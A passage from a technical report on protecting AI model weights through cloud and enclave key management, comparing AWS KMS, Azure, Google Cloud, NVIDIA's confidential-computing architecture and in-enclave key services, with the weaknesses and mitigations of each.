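The policy-edit attack from a stolen administrator account also becomes harder to detect. The thief can leave the key policy alone and use IAM to give a role permission to decrypt. An alarm triggered only by key policy changes wouldn't go off.

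Trail of Bits recommends naming a specific user or role instead of root, or explicitly denying access to everyone else. Whoever manages the key should not also be able to decrypt with it. AWS suggests the smaller change of allowing the account every action except Decrypt. This is probably not enough on its own, because IAM policies could still grant the right to edit the key policy or to call ReEncrypt, which unwraps a DEK inside KMS and wraps it again under a different KEK. ReEncrypt doesn't support attestation, so someone with access to it could rewrap the DEK under a KEK that has no enclave rule and decrypt it there.

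### Revoking and losing keys

A policy change takes time to take full effect because AWS has to copy the new version across its systems. After an owner removes a flawed image from the policy, some KMS servers may still accept that image for a short time.

AWS makes it easy to rotate a compromised KEK, but Trail of Bits notes that DEKs wrapped by the old version remain decryptable. To shut out someone who could use the old KEK, the owner has to replace the DEK and re-encrypt the weights, which still doesn't protect copies already stolen.

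An attacker who deletes the KEK makes every DEK under it, and the weights those DEKs encrypt, permanently unreadable. AWS deletes keys only after a waiting period. Trail of Bits advises making that period long enough for a team to notice and respond, setting an alarm on deletion requests, and blocking them with an organisation-wide rule. AWS keeps each key in several HSMs within a region, so the key survives the failure of one machine. To survive the loss of a whole region, a lab needs multi-region keys. With or without them, it has to back up its wrapped DEKs itself, because AWS doesn't.

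### Making the policy unchangeable

An owner who considers the right to edit the policy too dangerous might try to remove it from everyone, and Trail of Bits shows how. The owner adds a statement that denies PutKeyPolicy, the operation that replaces a key policy, to every user and role. AWS normally refuses such a statement because it locks the owner out, so the owner must override a safety check to install it. In AWS, an explicit denial takes precedence over any permission, so even a full administrator can't edit the policy afterwards.

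This stops a thief from editing the policy to delete the attestation rule or add an image to the approved list.

Trail of Bits also wants to let outsiders confirm that the people running a service can't access its keys. The enclave contains a hash of the approved policy. Before each request, it fetches the current policy from KMS and stops if its hash doesn't match. Without the ban on edits, an insider could change the policy just after the check passed.

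Taken literally, the scheme is circular when the policy tests PCR0, because the policy would contain the hash of the image and the image would contain the hash of the policy. Neither could be finished first. One solution is to leave the PCR0 value blank when hashing the policy and have the enclave separately compare that value with its own measurement. Testing PCR8 instead also avoids the problem, because the signing certificate doesn't depend on the contents of the image.

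A frozen policy based on PCR0 makes updates difficult, because every new build of the loader has a new PCR0 that the policy will never accept. For each update, the owner has to create another KEK with a new policy and move the model to it. ReEncrypt can't do this under a policy that requires attestation, so either the old enclave performs the transfer, which its code must already support, or the owner encrypts the model again from another copy. The owner also can't remove a flawed image from the old policy, and can only block it by disabling or deleting the KEK for every enclave that uses it. A frozen policy based on PCR8 allows updates, but whoever holds the signing key can then approve new code.

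Freezing the key policy doesn't freeze IAM policies or grants (separate permissions attached to a key), which can also authorise use of the key. An owner who freezes the faulty example above makes its account-wide access permanent.

The larger limit is that AWS Support can, according to Trail of Bits, undo the freeze by restoring the key's default policy, which gives the whole account access. AWS tells customers in its documentation to contact Support if they have locked themselves out of a key. The reviewer doesn't know how AWS authenticates these requests and thinks staff are unlikely to check whether the key belongs to an enclave system. An attacker who controls the lab's administrator account could therefore make a believable request from the genuine account.

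The review reports no case of this. Persuading a support team is slower than editing a policy and leaves more traces, so the freeze still gives the owner some protection. Trail of Bits suggests that a public record of policy changes would let outsiders notice a restoration, but it knows of no such record for AWS keys that outsiders could verify.

### Whether AWS staff can reach the key

AWS disputes that its employees could take a customer's key. Its HSMs are validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and are designed so that nobody, including AWS staff, can retrieve a plaintext key. AWS says key material is in plaintext only inside the HSMs and only while in use. Multi-region keys do travel from an HSM in one region to an HSM in another.

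These claims concern the KEK, not the DEK, which KMS has to send out. Trail of Bits thinks that KMS most likely ends the TLS connection outside the HSM, and that it probably encrypts the DEK to the enclave's public key there as well. If so, the plaintext DEK passes briefly through an ordinary KMS server. An insider who controlled that server could read the DEK and, because the TLS connection would end there, alter the enclave's traffic. Trail of Bits presents this as a guess made from outside, but owners have reason to take it seriously, because stealing the DEK is enough to steal the weights.

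AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* also describes the Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath the servers that run customers' workloads, as having "zero operator access", meaning that no person or system at AWS can log in to a host or read a customer's memory. AWS has put the controls behind this claim into its Service Terms, which makes them a contractual promise to customers.

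Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such promises are hard for outsiders to check. They add that a provider whose staff can't log in still has a control plane, the administrative interfaces used to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policies. For example, AWS Support can restore a key policy.

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine its claims about Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven of these claims in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, and concluded that the design fully supported all seven. The claims were that AWS staff cannot log in to a host, reach customer content through an administrative interface, read encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic; that the administrative interfaces always require authorisation and keep logs;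 and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

They relied on interviews with Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, as well as screen sharing and internal documents that they read on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing. They left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards that control each server, and physical security. They also said they could not confirm that the system AWS had built matched the design AWS showed them.

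The review is reasonable evidence that AWS set out to build hosts its staff can't access, but much weaker evidence about the finished machines. None of the seven claims concerns AWS KMS, so the review doesn't show whether a KMS insider could see a DEK. AWS (2026) nevertheless states in its slides that NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", which covers more than the consultants examined.

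AWS has since worked on one of the missing parts, formal verification of the hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that its code meets its specification. Saidi, who presents the project in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, is an AWS vice president, so this too is the provider's own account.

### AWS machines with GPUs

A Nitro enclave consists of processor cores and memory taken from its host instance and has no GPU, so the owner of a large model needs an alternative. In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for whole instances. Until then, as AWS (2025) acknowledged, customers could configure an instance to keep out their own administrators but could not verify that a running instance had that configuration. Instance attestation uses NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that records measurements as the instance starts and signs them in an attestation document. KMS supports the same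 five operations for these documents and again encrypts its response with the public key each one contains.

AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*, in its edition for the European Sovereign Cloud, includes these families of GPU instances:

| Use | Instance families that support NitroTPM |
|---|---|
| Large models | P5, P5e, P5en, P6-B200, P6-B300, P6e-GB200 |
| Smaller models and graphics | G4dn, G5, G6, G6e, G6f, Gr6, Gr6f, G7, G7e |

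The P4 family, which uses NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs, is not listed. The Trn2, Trn2u, Inf1 and Inf2 families, which use AWS's own AI chips, qualify. AWS's published list for its ordinary regions omits G7 and P6e-GB200, so an owner planning to use either should check the region first. None of these machines can use NitroTPM in AWS Outposts, which runs AWS in a customer's own building, or in the small sites AWS calls Local Zones and Wavelength Zones.

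A KMS key policy for an attested instance can test the instance's PCR values, but AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* lists no condition for evidence from the GPU. AWS recommends testing PCR4 and PCR12 for an ordinary boot, and PCR7 for Secure Boot, which runs only signed boot code. KMS can therefore confirm that the instance started the approved software, but it can't require the GPU to be genuine or to have its own protections switched on. The owner could add a GPU check to the image that runs before the instance requests the key. KMS would then rely on the image to do the check properly, although the measurement would show that the checking code was present.

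An instance that started with approved software may no longer be running it. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the measurements describe the instance's initial state, and that later changes alter the measurements only if they survive a restart. An attacker who gets into a running instance and alters a program in memory could still produce an attestation document that passes. AWS supplies tools to make this harder, including a read-only file system and a check on each block the instance reads from it.

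AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* offers a sample image with no interactive access but leaves the configuration to the owner. An image with remote login enabled would still attest successfully, and an administrator could log in and copy the weights after KMS had released the key. If the owner wants a key service other than AWS KMS to decide whether to release the key, AWS requires them to write their own code to receive and validate the attestation documents.

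### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft and Google also connect their key services to attestation, but in both clouds a separate attestation service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, and the rules for the key apply to that token. The comparison below is based on the designs the two companies had published by 2025. The last row, on GPU support, is the most likely to be out of date because that support changes quickly.

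| | AWS KMS | Azure secure key release | Google Cloud KMS with Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | KMS itself | Microsoft Azure Attestation, which issues a token to present to the key service | Google's attestation service, which issues a token to present to the identity system |
| What the policy can test | PCR values and the caller's role | Claims in the token, such as the enclave type and its measurements | The container image or its signer, debug mode, and the workload's account |
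| Whether GPU evidence counts | No | Not directly; software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU separately | Yes, the token can report whether the GPU's confidential mode is on |

The designs also differ in where the keys end up. AWS KMS keeps the KEK and returns only the DEK. Azure releases the key named in the request, encrypted so that only the attested enclave can read it. If that key is a KEK, the enclave can unwrap every DEK the KEK protects, so an owner with several models is safer giving each its own KEK. Google's KMS keeps the KEK, as AWS does, but returns the DEK without encrypting it to a key from the enclave, so only the TLS connection protects the DEK in transit.

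On Google's system, an attacker who can edit policies could let the wrong program use the key by loosening either the token conditions in the identity system or the decrypt permission on the key. Azure puts the release policy on the key and lets the owner mark it as immutable, after which customers cannot change it. This is cleaner than the freeze AWS customers have to improvise, but updates are just as awkward if the policy names one exact image.

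## Key management run by the model owner

A model owner that runs its own KMS, rather than relying on the cloud provider's, decides when to release keys but also takes on much of the provider's work. NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models, last updated in June 2026, applies this approach in a harder setting than a rented cloud. The model owner has to send its weights to the customer's own servers, in the customer's own building. A hospital that won't let patient notes leave its network could run a commercial model this way, but its administrators would then control the machines that hold the weights.

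According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture, the model owner "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". Whether that holds for a given installation depends mostly on who runs the KMS.

### The release flow

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out nine steps:

1. The model owner builds and signs the enclave image, encrypts the model, and uploads the keys and the key-release policy to an on-premises KMS.
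2. The platform operator, meaning whoever runs the servers, configures the firmware, the host system and the GPU's confidential mode.
3. The operator starts the enclave, a confidential virtual machine, from the owner's image.
4. The verifier issues a nonce, in this case a fresh number for a single exchange. A program in the enclave collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the image's measurements, and binds it all to the nonce.
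5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with its reference values, the measurements it should expect.
6. The key broker, the part of the KMS that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided.
7. The broker sends the model key into the enclave over a secure channel.
8. The enclave decrypts the model inside protected memory.
9. The inference service starts accepting requests.

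NVIDIA's verifier is stricter than AWS KMS in two ways. It rejects evidence that doesn't contain its current nonce, so a captured response can't be reused later, whereas AWS accepts an attestation document for up to five minutes. It also rejects a GPU in an unapproved state, which an AWS key policy can't do.

Separating the verifier from the broker gives an attacker another target. The broker acts on the verifier's result, so an attacker who can forge that result, or add a measurement to the reference values, can get the key without compromising the broker. The channel in step 7 also has to end inside the attested enclave, not on the host.

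NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes how the parties can test this setup before going live. They first check that an approved enclave receives a harmless sample key. Then they change the firmware image, the number of virtual processors, the disk image or the GPU's mode, and check that the enclave receives no key. NVIDIA gives the expected results and the records to keep, but no results from customers' sites, so an owner still has to run the tests on each installation.

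### Who may hold the key

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party a set of responsibilities and lists what it must not have. The entries that concern keys come down to this:

| Party | What it controls | May it hold the model key? |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, enclave image, encryption, key-release policy | Yes |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy, KMS and HSM settings | Yes, as its job requires |
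| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, storage | No |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Inputs, approved users, retention of logs | No |
| Supplier of the enclave software | Attestation client and measurement tools | Only if it has explicitly agreed to run the key-release service |
| Application developer | Gateway and user-facing software | No |

The key-release policy appears in two rows because, according to NVIDIA, the model owner defines the policy and the key-release authority implements it. One company can do both jobs. If two companies split them, the owner can write a perfect policy and still lose the weights, because the authority could install a different one. NVIDIA lists "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator" among the dangers that the architecture doesn't protect against.

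### A KMS in the customer's building

The first step of the flow puts the keys in an on-premises KMS, and NVIDIA uses "on-premises" to mean the customer's site. This is hard to reconcile with the table. If the customer's IT department administers the KMS, the customer both operates the platform and controls key release, so its staff can add their own image to the reference values and receive the key. The KMS would then not be external, because the hosting party would control it.

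NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* leaves it to each deployment's contract and configuration to specify who owns the model-key policy. To protect the model, it recommends that the model owner control that policy while the customer controls infrastructure and availability.

The owner could try to enforce this by installing an HSM at the customer's site and keeping the administrator credentials, while the customer supplies power and a network connection. But the broker in front of the HSM also needs protection. If it runs on an ordinary server, an administrator of that server could read DEKs as they pass through or use the broker's login to have the HSM unwrap more of them. The customer must therefore have no administrative access to the HSM or the broker's server.

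Fortanix, the security company whose products NVIDIA uses in its worked example, sells its KMS both as a hosted service and as software for the customer's site. An owner could also run a KMS in its own data centre. The design implies these differences:

| Where the KMS runs | Who could change the release rules | Who could cut the enclave off from the KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hosted service | The owner's administrators, and vendor staff with enough access | Customer, network carriers, vendor |
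| Owner's site | The owner's administrators | Customer, network carriers, owner |
| Customer's site | Whoever administers the KMS there | Customer |

Fortanix splits the work between two products. One checks attestation and gives a certificate to each enclave that passes, and the other stores the keys. The enclave presumably uses that certificate to identify itself to the key store. If so, anyone who controls the certificate authority could obtain keys, and the owner should protect the authority as carefully as the key store.

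Each test server in NVIDIA's worked example had eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with about 760 GiB of memory in total, less than the 931 GiB a trillion-byte model takes up before any working space. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives each enclave on this hardware only one GPU, with roughly 96 GB. NVIDIA supports larger configurations, including several B200 GPUs in one enclave, but this example isn't evidence of how they perform.

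### The Kubernetes version and Trustee

Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which starts, stops and moves programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Cluster administrators can normally open a command line inside any running program, which would let them copy the weights. The Kubernetes version of the architecture uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each pod (the smallest unit Kubernetes deploys) inside an enclave. The project's Trustee software checks evidence and releases keys.

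NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* divides the work among several components:

| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation Agent | In the enclave | Supplies the attestation evidence |
| Confidential Data Hub | In the enclave | Receives secrets from Trustee and decrypts container images and storage |
| Attestation Service | In Trustee | Checks the evidence from the processor, GPU, image and runtime policy |
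| Reference-value store | With Trustee | Holds the measurements that the owner has approved |
| Key Broker Service | In Trustee | Releases or unwraps the model key after a successful check |
| KMS or HSM | Behind the broker | Keeps the long-term keys |

Another program in the enclave, the Kata agent, enforces a fixed list of permitted commands. In NVIDIA's example, the agent blocks `kubectl exec`, the usual way to open a command line in a pod. The enclave also downloads and unpacks the container image itself, so the host handles only ciphertext.

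An owner can pack the weights into that encrypted image. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes this because companies already have tools for distributing container images. Red Hat described the work as exploratory and not part of a supported product.

NVIDIA released its open-source version for general use in May 2026, but the release does not include the HSM. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* leaves out the key vault because it needs a hardware-backed product. The matching edition of NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a highly available Trustee and a separate KMS behind it as "operator configuration choices not covered by the GA release". The owner therefore has to choose, connect and test the parts that protect the KEK and keep the service running.

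An HSM behind the broker limits the damage if an attacker takes over the broker's server. The attacker can still get DEKs through the broker but can't copy the KEK out of the HSM. Once the owner removes the attacker and changes the login, the attacker can't unwrap any DEKs they haven't already obtained.

NVIDIA lets the operator run Trustee inside or outside the model's cluster. If Trustee runs on an ordinary server inside the cluster, the cluster's administrators, whom the architecture is meant to exclude, could probably change its policy or read its memory. The owner should run Trustee outside the cluster or in an enclave of its own.

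The enclave also has to connect to the right broker. NVIDIA warns that an administrator can tamper with ordinary settings that Kubernetes passes to a pod. If the broker's address and certificate were passed this way, an administrator could point the enclave at a false broker and have it load a substitute model. Building the address and certificate into the measured image avoids this.

### Which connections the KMS needs

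The enclave initiates the connection to the KMS, so an owner that runs the KMS at its own site must provide at least one address that the customer's network can reach. In NVIDIA's design for virtual machines, the enclave may open encrypted web connections to the key broker, to the registry that stores its images, and to an NVIDIA service with reference data about the GPU. The firewall blocks its access to the rest of the internet. Only an approved gateway may send requests to the model.

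NVIDIA's terms of use list three online attestation services, including one that reports whether a certificate is still valid. These services can see the address of any machine that contacts them, so NVIDIA could learn roughly when and where an enclave is starting. The owner can avoid this by using a local cache instead of connecting to NVIDIA.

The platform operator and the network carriers can also see that an enclave has contacted the KMS, which usually means that a model is loading. They can delay or block the connection. The usual network protections each deal with part of the problem:

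| Protection | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| TLS that ends inside the enclave | Reading or altering the messages, and posing as the KMS | Visible addresses and timing, blocking, and strangers connecting to the KMS |
| Private link between the sites | Connections from the public internet | Observation and blocking by the customer or the link's provider |
| Accepting only certain source addresses | Connections from most other places | Attackers already on the customer's network |

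If the verifier works properly, even an attacker who controls the network between the enclave and the KMS can't get the DEK, because the nonce prevents the reuse of old evidence and the secure channel ends inside the enclave.

An attacker with suitable hardware and a copy of the owner's image could start an extra enclave, which would attest correctly because it is genuine. If the policy tests only the measurements, the KMS will release the key to that enclave. The attacker still can't read the weights but may be able to send prompts to a copy of the model the owner never authorised. This is a good reason for the broker to check the requester's identity as well as the evidence, as NVIDIA's sixth step requires.

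A sound attestation check also doesn't protect the code that parses the evidence before the check. The KMS has to run this code on input from unauthenticated senders. If the code has a memory flaw, an attacker who can reach the KMS over the network could exploit it without having an enclave. Private links and source restrictions are most useful here because they reduce the number of people who can reach the KMS.

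Blocking access to the KMS reduces availability but does not compromise secrecy. A new enclave that cannot reach the KMS should fail without loading the model, and service can resume once the connection is restored. A DEK leak cannot be undone, so the KMS should refuse any request it cannot fully verify.

During an outage, an engineer under pressure to restore the service might switch off the GPU check or approve an unreviewed image, and either could lead to a loss of secrecy. Emergency access passes NVIDIA's tests only if it exposes neither the model nor the key.

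Some customers will want no outside connection. NVIDIA's design allows this if the site stores the GPU reference data in advance and runs the KMS locally, but the owner can then no longer reach the KMS to withdraw a key.

### Connecting a cloud KMS to the owner's key store

An owner can also use the cloud's key service but connect it to a key store the owner runs. AWS launched External Key Store for this in November 2022 (AWS, 2022), and Google offers a similar service called External Key Manager. Both are aimed mainly at organisations whose regulators want the keys outside the cloud.

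The AWS version encrypts each DEK twice. According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS KMS first wraps the DEK with its own key, then sends the result to a proxy program that the owner runs. The owner's key manager adds the second layer. Neither AWS nor the owner can remove both layers alone, and only ciphertext passes between them.

Combining this with AWS's description of attested requests, an enclave would get its key as follows:

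1. The enclave sends AWS KMS the doubly wrapped DEK and an attestation document.
2. AWS KMS checks the document against the key policy.
3. AWS KMS sends the wrapped DEK to the owner's proxy in a signed request.
4. The owner's key manager removes the outer layer and returns the result, which is still encrypted.
5. AWS KMS removes the inner layer and so holds the plaintext DEK.
6. AWS KMS encrypts the DEK to the enclave's public key and returns it.

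AWS says that requests to use these keys take the same parameters as requests for any other key. This implies that attestation works with them, although an owner should test it before depending on it.

The fifth step is the main weakness because the cloud service handles the plaintext DEK there, as it also does when it generates a new one. The external key prevents an AWS insider from unwrapping a stored DEK without sending a request to the owner's proxy, where the owner can log or refuse it. However, an insider who can observe the internal operation of AWS KMS can still capture the DEK during a legitimate request.

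A stolen AWS administrator account also remains dangerous. The proxy can apply its own rules, and AWS says the proxy receives details such as the caller's identity and the key's identifier. But AWS KMS, not the proxy, checks the attestation document. A thief could delete the attestation rule from the AWS policy and then request the DEK using the enclave's role. The proxy might be unable to distinguish this from a normal request. The owner would do better to keep the proxy off until an enclave is due to start, or to have a person approve each release.

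Google's service also sends each request to the owner's key manager, and Google Cloud says it never caches or stores the external key. The owner has to grant a cloud project access to the key before the project can use it. With an additional feature called Key Access Justifications, Google Cloud attaches a reason to each request, and the owner can approve or deny the request. Google supplies the reason, so this control depends on Google reporting it accurately.

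The owner's key manager may be able to check attestation itself on Google's cloud. Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources* describes a confidential virtual machine that generates a DEK and has the Thales key manager wrap it. Thales configures the KEK so that the key manager unwraps the DEK only for an attested virtual machine. This is closer to a true external KMS, because editing Google's policies doesn't change the rule in the Thales product. If a Google storage service does the encryption instead, it has to use the plaintext DEK.

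AWS advises most customers against external key stores, saying the extra work and the risk of outages outweigh the "perceived security benefits". AWS has an interest in persuading customers that its own key service is safe enough, although it charges the same for both kinds of key. Its warning is aimed at companies whose storage, databases and servers all call the KMS constantly. An enclave that loads a model needs the KMS only at startup, so an owner who uses the external store only for weights has a much lower risk of outages.

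### What the owner can revoke

AWS calls the proxy a "kill switch". When the owner turns it off, AWS KMS can't unwrap any more DEKs, but services that already have a DEK in memory keep working. AWS's storage service may keep a DEK for a few minutes. For a virtual disk, the server's hardware holds the DEK for as long as the disk is attached, and AWS notes that a disk in continuous use could go months or years without contacting the KMS.

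AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* says that disabling a KEK affects the DEKs under it only when something next needs the KEK. An enclave that is already running a model can therefore keep running it until the enclave restarts. If a lab has 40 enclaves that each restart once a week, and it disables the KEK on Monday morning, some of them could still be answering prompts on Sunday night.

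Disabling a key in a KMS that belongs entirely to the owner also doesn't stop an enclave that is already running. NVIDIA's test for a disabled key checks that decryption fails when the enclave boots or starts the service. A running enclave has to be shut down, and on a customer's premises the customer has to do it. An owner in a payment dispute could prevent the next restart but couldn't stop the current session.

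The owner could build a time limit into the image. For example, the loader could ask the KMS for permission every 24 hours and erase the key and the weights if it receives none. A hostile host could block the request, but this would only make the model stop sooner. The host could also try to slow the enclave's clock, so the loader needs a time source the host can't alter. With this limit, a KMS outage longer than a day would stop every enclave.

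### The owner's duties

With a cloud-native KMS, the provider looks after the HSMs and the servers around them. AWS lists what passes to the customer with an external key store, down to the power supply, cooling and operating system. Most of these jobs also exist for an owner with a fully external KMS:

| Duty | What the work includes | What neglect can cost |
|---|---|---|
| HSM or equivalent | Buying, configuring and replacing devices; running more than one | Secrecy and availability |
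| Patching | Updating the proxy or broker, the verifier and their operating systems | Mainly secrecy |
| Backups | Keeping protected copies of the KEK and the wrapped DEKs, and testing recovery | Availability, or secrecy if a copy leaks |
| Staff access | Deciding who can edit policies, approve images and use emergency access | Mainly secrecy |
| Reference values | Adding new measurements and removing old ones | Availability if late, secrecy if wrong |
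| Certificates and credentials | Replacing them before they expire | Mainly availability |
| Monitoring | Reviewing releases, refusals and failures | Slower discovery of theft or outages |

With AWS's double encryption, a DEK becomes unrecoverable if the owner loses the external key or if someone deletes the matching key in AWS KMS. Still having the external key doesn't help in the second case, because AWS can't recreate the deleted key. An owner who needs a backup should wrap a second copy of each DEK under an unrelated KEK and guard that KEK just as carefully.

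AWS's *KMS keys in external key stores* says that these keys also can't rotate automatically or span several regions. A lab that runs its model in two regions therefore needs a separate key in each. AWS recommends that the proxy accept two valid credentials at once, so that the owner can replace one without interrupting service.

Updating reference values is likely to be the most frequent job, and it is often prompted by a change at another company. NVIDIA's acceptance tests call for a refusal if the firmware or even the number of virtual processors differs from the approved build. So if a customer updates its servers without warning, its enclaves may not restart. The safe order is for the owner to test the new configuration, add its measurements, let the customer move its enclaves across, and only then remove the old values. If nobody removes them, the KMS will keep releasing the key to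 software with known flaws.

Requests to add measurements can also be fraudulent. An attacker who has taken over a customer's email account could report an urgent firmware update and supply the measurements of a malicious build. The owner should work out the expected values from the signed release instead of copying them from the message, and have a second person approve the change. NVIDIA asks that each key-release record include the policy version, which lets the owner find any key the KMS released under unapproved rules.

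## Key management inside an enclave

A cloud-native or external KMS has administrators who can change its rules and, in some cases, read its keys. An in-enclave KMS is meant to work without such administrators, but the owner still has to load the weights, preserve the key across restarts and update the program. Each of these tasks can again give a person or an outside machine access to the key.

### One enclave or two

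In the co-resident form, the KMS is an extra service in the enclave that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this form, which best fits RAND's rule that the key never leave the enclave. In the separate form, the KMS runs in its own enclave and sends keys to the enclaves that run the model. A lab with one server in a customer's building might choose the co-resident form, while a lab with 40 GPU servers would probably prefer a small KMS enclave that serves them all.

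A separate KMS can be a much simpler program than an inference enclave because it only has to read key requests. An inference enclave handles prompts from strangers and contains GPU drivers and large software libraries. If the KMS runs inside that enclave, a flaw in any of this code could expose the key. This makes little difference for a single model, because the decrypted weights are in the same memory and an attacker can take them directly. It matters more if the KMS also holds keys for other models.

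A separate KMS can also keep running while the owner restarts or replaces the loader, but the key then has to cross a network.

### Creating the key and encrypting the weights

With a co-resident KMS, the owner prepares the model roughly like this:

1. The owner starts the approved image and checks its attestation document.
2. The enclave draws 32 random bytes from a source the host can't predict. These become the DEK.
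3. The owner opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and uploads the weights.
4. The enclave encrypts the weights under the DEK and writes the ciphertext to the host's disk or a storage bucket.
5. The owner destroys its readable copy of the weights or locks it away.

Nobody outside the enclave has ever had the DEK, but weights trained outside an enclave were readable in ordinary memory and storage before step 1. The owner has to account for the checkpoints saved during training as well as the finished model.

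Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two ways to deal with this. The owner can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted copy exists, or it can train the model entirely inside an enclave. Destroying the weights is cheaper, but it is hard to prove that no copy survives. Fine-tuning in an enclave is a partial solution because, although the final weights have never been outside it, a thief who has the original model already has most of what they wanted.

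Destroying the readable copies also means that an owner who loses the DEK has to train the model again.

### Keeping the key through a restart

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops. For enclaves without persistent storage, Pattern Labs and Anthropic name a reproducible source of secret random numbers as an alternative. A restarted enclave can use it to generate the same secret again.

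Sealing lets an enclave recover its state after a restart. The chip combines a value unique to it with the enclave's measurement to derive a sealing key. The enclave encrypts its state with this key and gives the resulting file to the host. After a restart, the same code on the same chip gets the same sealing key and decrypts the file.

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) object in *Dstack* that sealing ties data to one machine. They add that the owner can't replace the chip's built-in secret, so if it leaks, the machine remains compromised even after a patch fixes the flaw that exposed it. A sealed key is lost if the machine breaks, and it is out of reach if the cloud provider starts the virtual machine on a different server. A new version of the code has a new measurement and can't open the old file, so the old version has to pass on the key before it shuts down.

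Phala Network, the company behind dstack, offers a local mode of this kind. According to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, the keys are sealed to one enclave and never leave it, and the mode suits development, testing and single-server installations.

Sealing also permits rollback, because the host stores the sealed file and can return an old copy. This is harmless for a DEK that never changes, since every copy contains the same key, but dangerous for data that does change, such as a list of approved images. Suppose a KMS approves images A and B on Monday. On Tuesday the owner finds a flaw in A and removes A from the list. On Wednesday the host restarts the KMS with Monday's file, which decrypts correctly and has a valid tag. The KMS now accepts A again, so the host starts A, waits for it to receive the key and exploits the flaw.

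The usual defence against old copies of the encrypted data is a counter that goes up with each change. Zhou and colleagues suggest storing the counter in the encrypted data and refusing any copy with a lower number than the last one known. But an enclave loses that last number when it restarts, so the number must also be stored somewhere else, where the host cannot reset it. Zhou and colleagues leave the counter to the developers of each application.

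An enclave needs sealing because it will stop at some point, when the server loses power or the software is patched. To install a new image without losing the key, the owner has to start the new enclave while the old one is still running, so that the old enclave can verify the new one and hand over the key. Even a single-machine deployment therefore needs an attestation check inside the KMS.

Running copies of the KMS on several machines is more reliable than running it on one. If one enclave restarts, it gets the key from another, and the owner can put the machines in different buildings so that one power cut doesn't stop them all. Replicas also help against rollback, because a restarted enclave can get the current list of approved images from the others. Google Research's *Parfait* lists a platform for rollback-protected computation in enclaves, built on Raft, an algorithm that requires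 a majority of machines to agree on every change. With five replicas, at least three must be running to record a change.

The simplest backup is to wrap the enclave's key under a KEK in an outside KMS, which works even if every enclave stops at once. However, whoever controls that KMS can unwrap the key, or change the rule that only an enclave may unwrap it, so the owner must again trust the administrators the enclave was supposed to exclude. The exposure is smaller than with an ordinary external KMS only because the backup is needed so rarely that the owner can keep it offline.

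A group of people can hold the backup instead. tkhq's *QuorumOS*, an operating system for enclaves, requires a minimum number of people to act together to set up an enclave and reconstruct its key. No administrator can do this alone, but if an enclave restarts unexpectedly at night, recovery may have to wait until enough people are available.

| Method | What the key survives | When the key is lost | Who else might get the key |
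|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | A restart of the same code on the same machine | The machine breaks, or an update skips the handover | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret |
| One enclave that never stops | Nothing that stops the enclave | A crash or power cut | Anyone who can pass as its successor |
| Replicated enclaves | The loss of some machines | Too many stop at once | Anyone who can pass as a replica |
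| Backup in an outside KMS | The loss of every enclave | The outside KMS loses its KEK | Whoever controls the outside KMS |
| Shares held by people | The loss of every enclave | Too few people still have their shares | Enough of those people acting together |

### From one server to a fleet

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a co-resident KMS removes the risk of external communication. On a single machine, this is true for the key, because the DEK stays in the enclave that generated it. The weights must still enter the enclave from outside, and prompts and answers still pass through the host.

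Now suppose the lab adds a second server. Server A has the DEK. Server B can download the encrypted weights but can't read them, so it needs the key from A:

1. B starts the approved image and makes an ephemeral key pair.
2. A sends B a fresh nonce.
3. B returns an attestation document that contains the nonce and its public key.
4. A checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements.
5. B checks A's attestation document in the same way, so that a hostile host can't pose as A.
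6. A encrypts the DEK to B's public key and sends it.

This is an ordinary key release in which A acts as the KMS. A needs a network connection, a verifier and a rule about which images to accept, and all three were reasons to avoid an external KMS.

B could instead make its own DEK, and the owner could upload the weights again. This avoids transferring the key, but the owner would have to verify B and send it a trillion bytes of weights, instead of A sending it a 32-byte key. The owner would also have to keep a readable copy of the model for the next server, which is probably a bigger risk than transferring the key.

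With a thousand servers, the first enclave's key has to reach 999 others. If each server restarts once a week, the fleet needs about 1,000 transfers a week, or six an hour, and each transfer relies on a verifier making the right decision. If any server can supply any other, all thousand enclaves can release the key, and all of them also process prompts from the public. A lab would do better to give the job of supplying the key to a few enclaves that do nothing else, which is the separate form of in-enclave KMS.

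A fleet therefore loses the main network advantage of the co-resident form, but it is still protected against whoever runs the KMS's server, and the traffic can stay on the lab's own network.

### How dstack-KMS works

dstack-KMS is a detailed example of the separate form. Zhou and colleagues designed it for blockchain applications, whose users may not want to trust either the developer or the company running the servers. Weights are not its main purpose, although Phala mentions encrypting them as a possible use.

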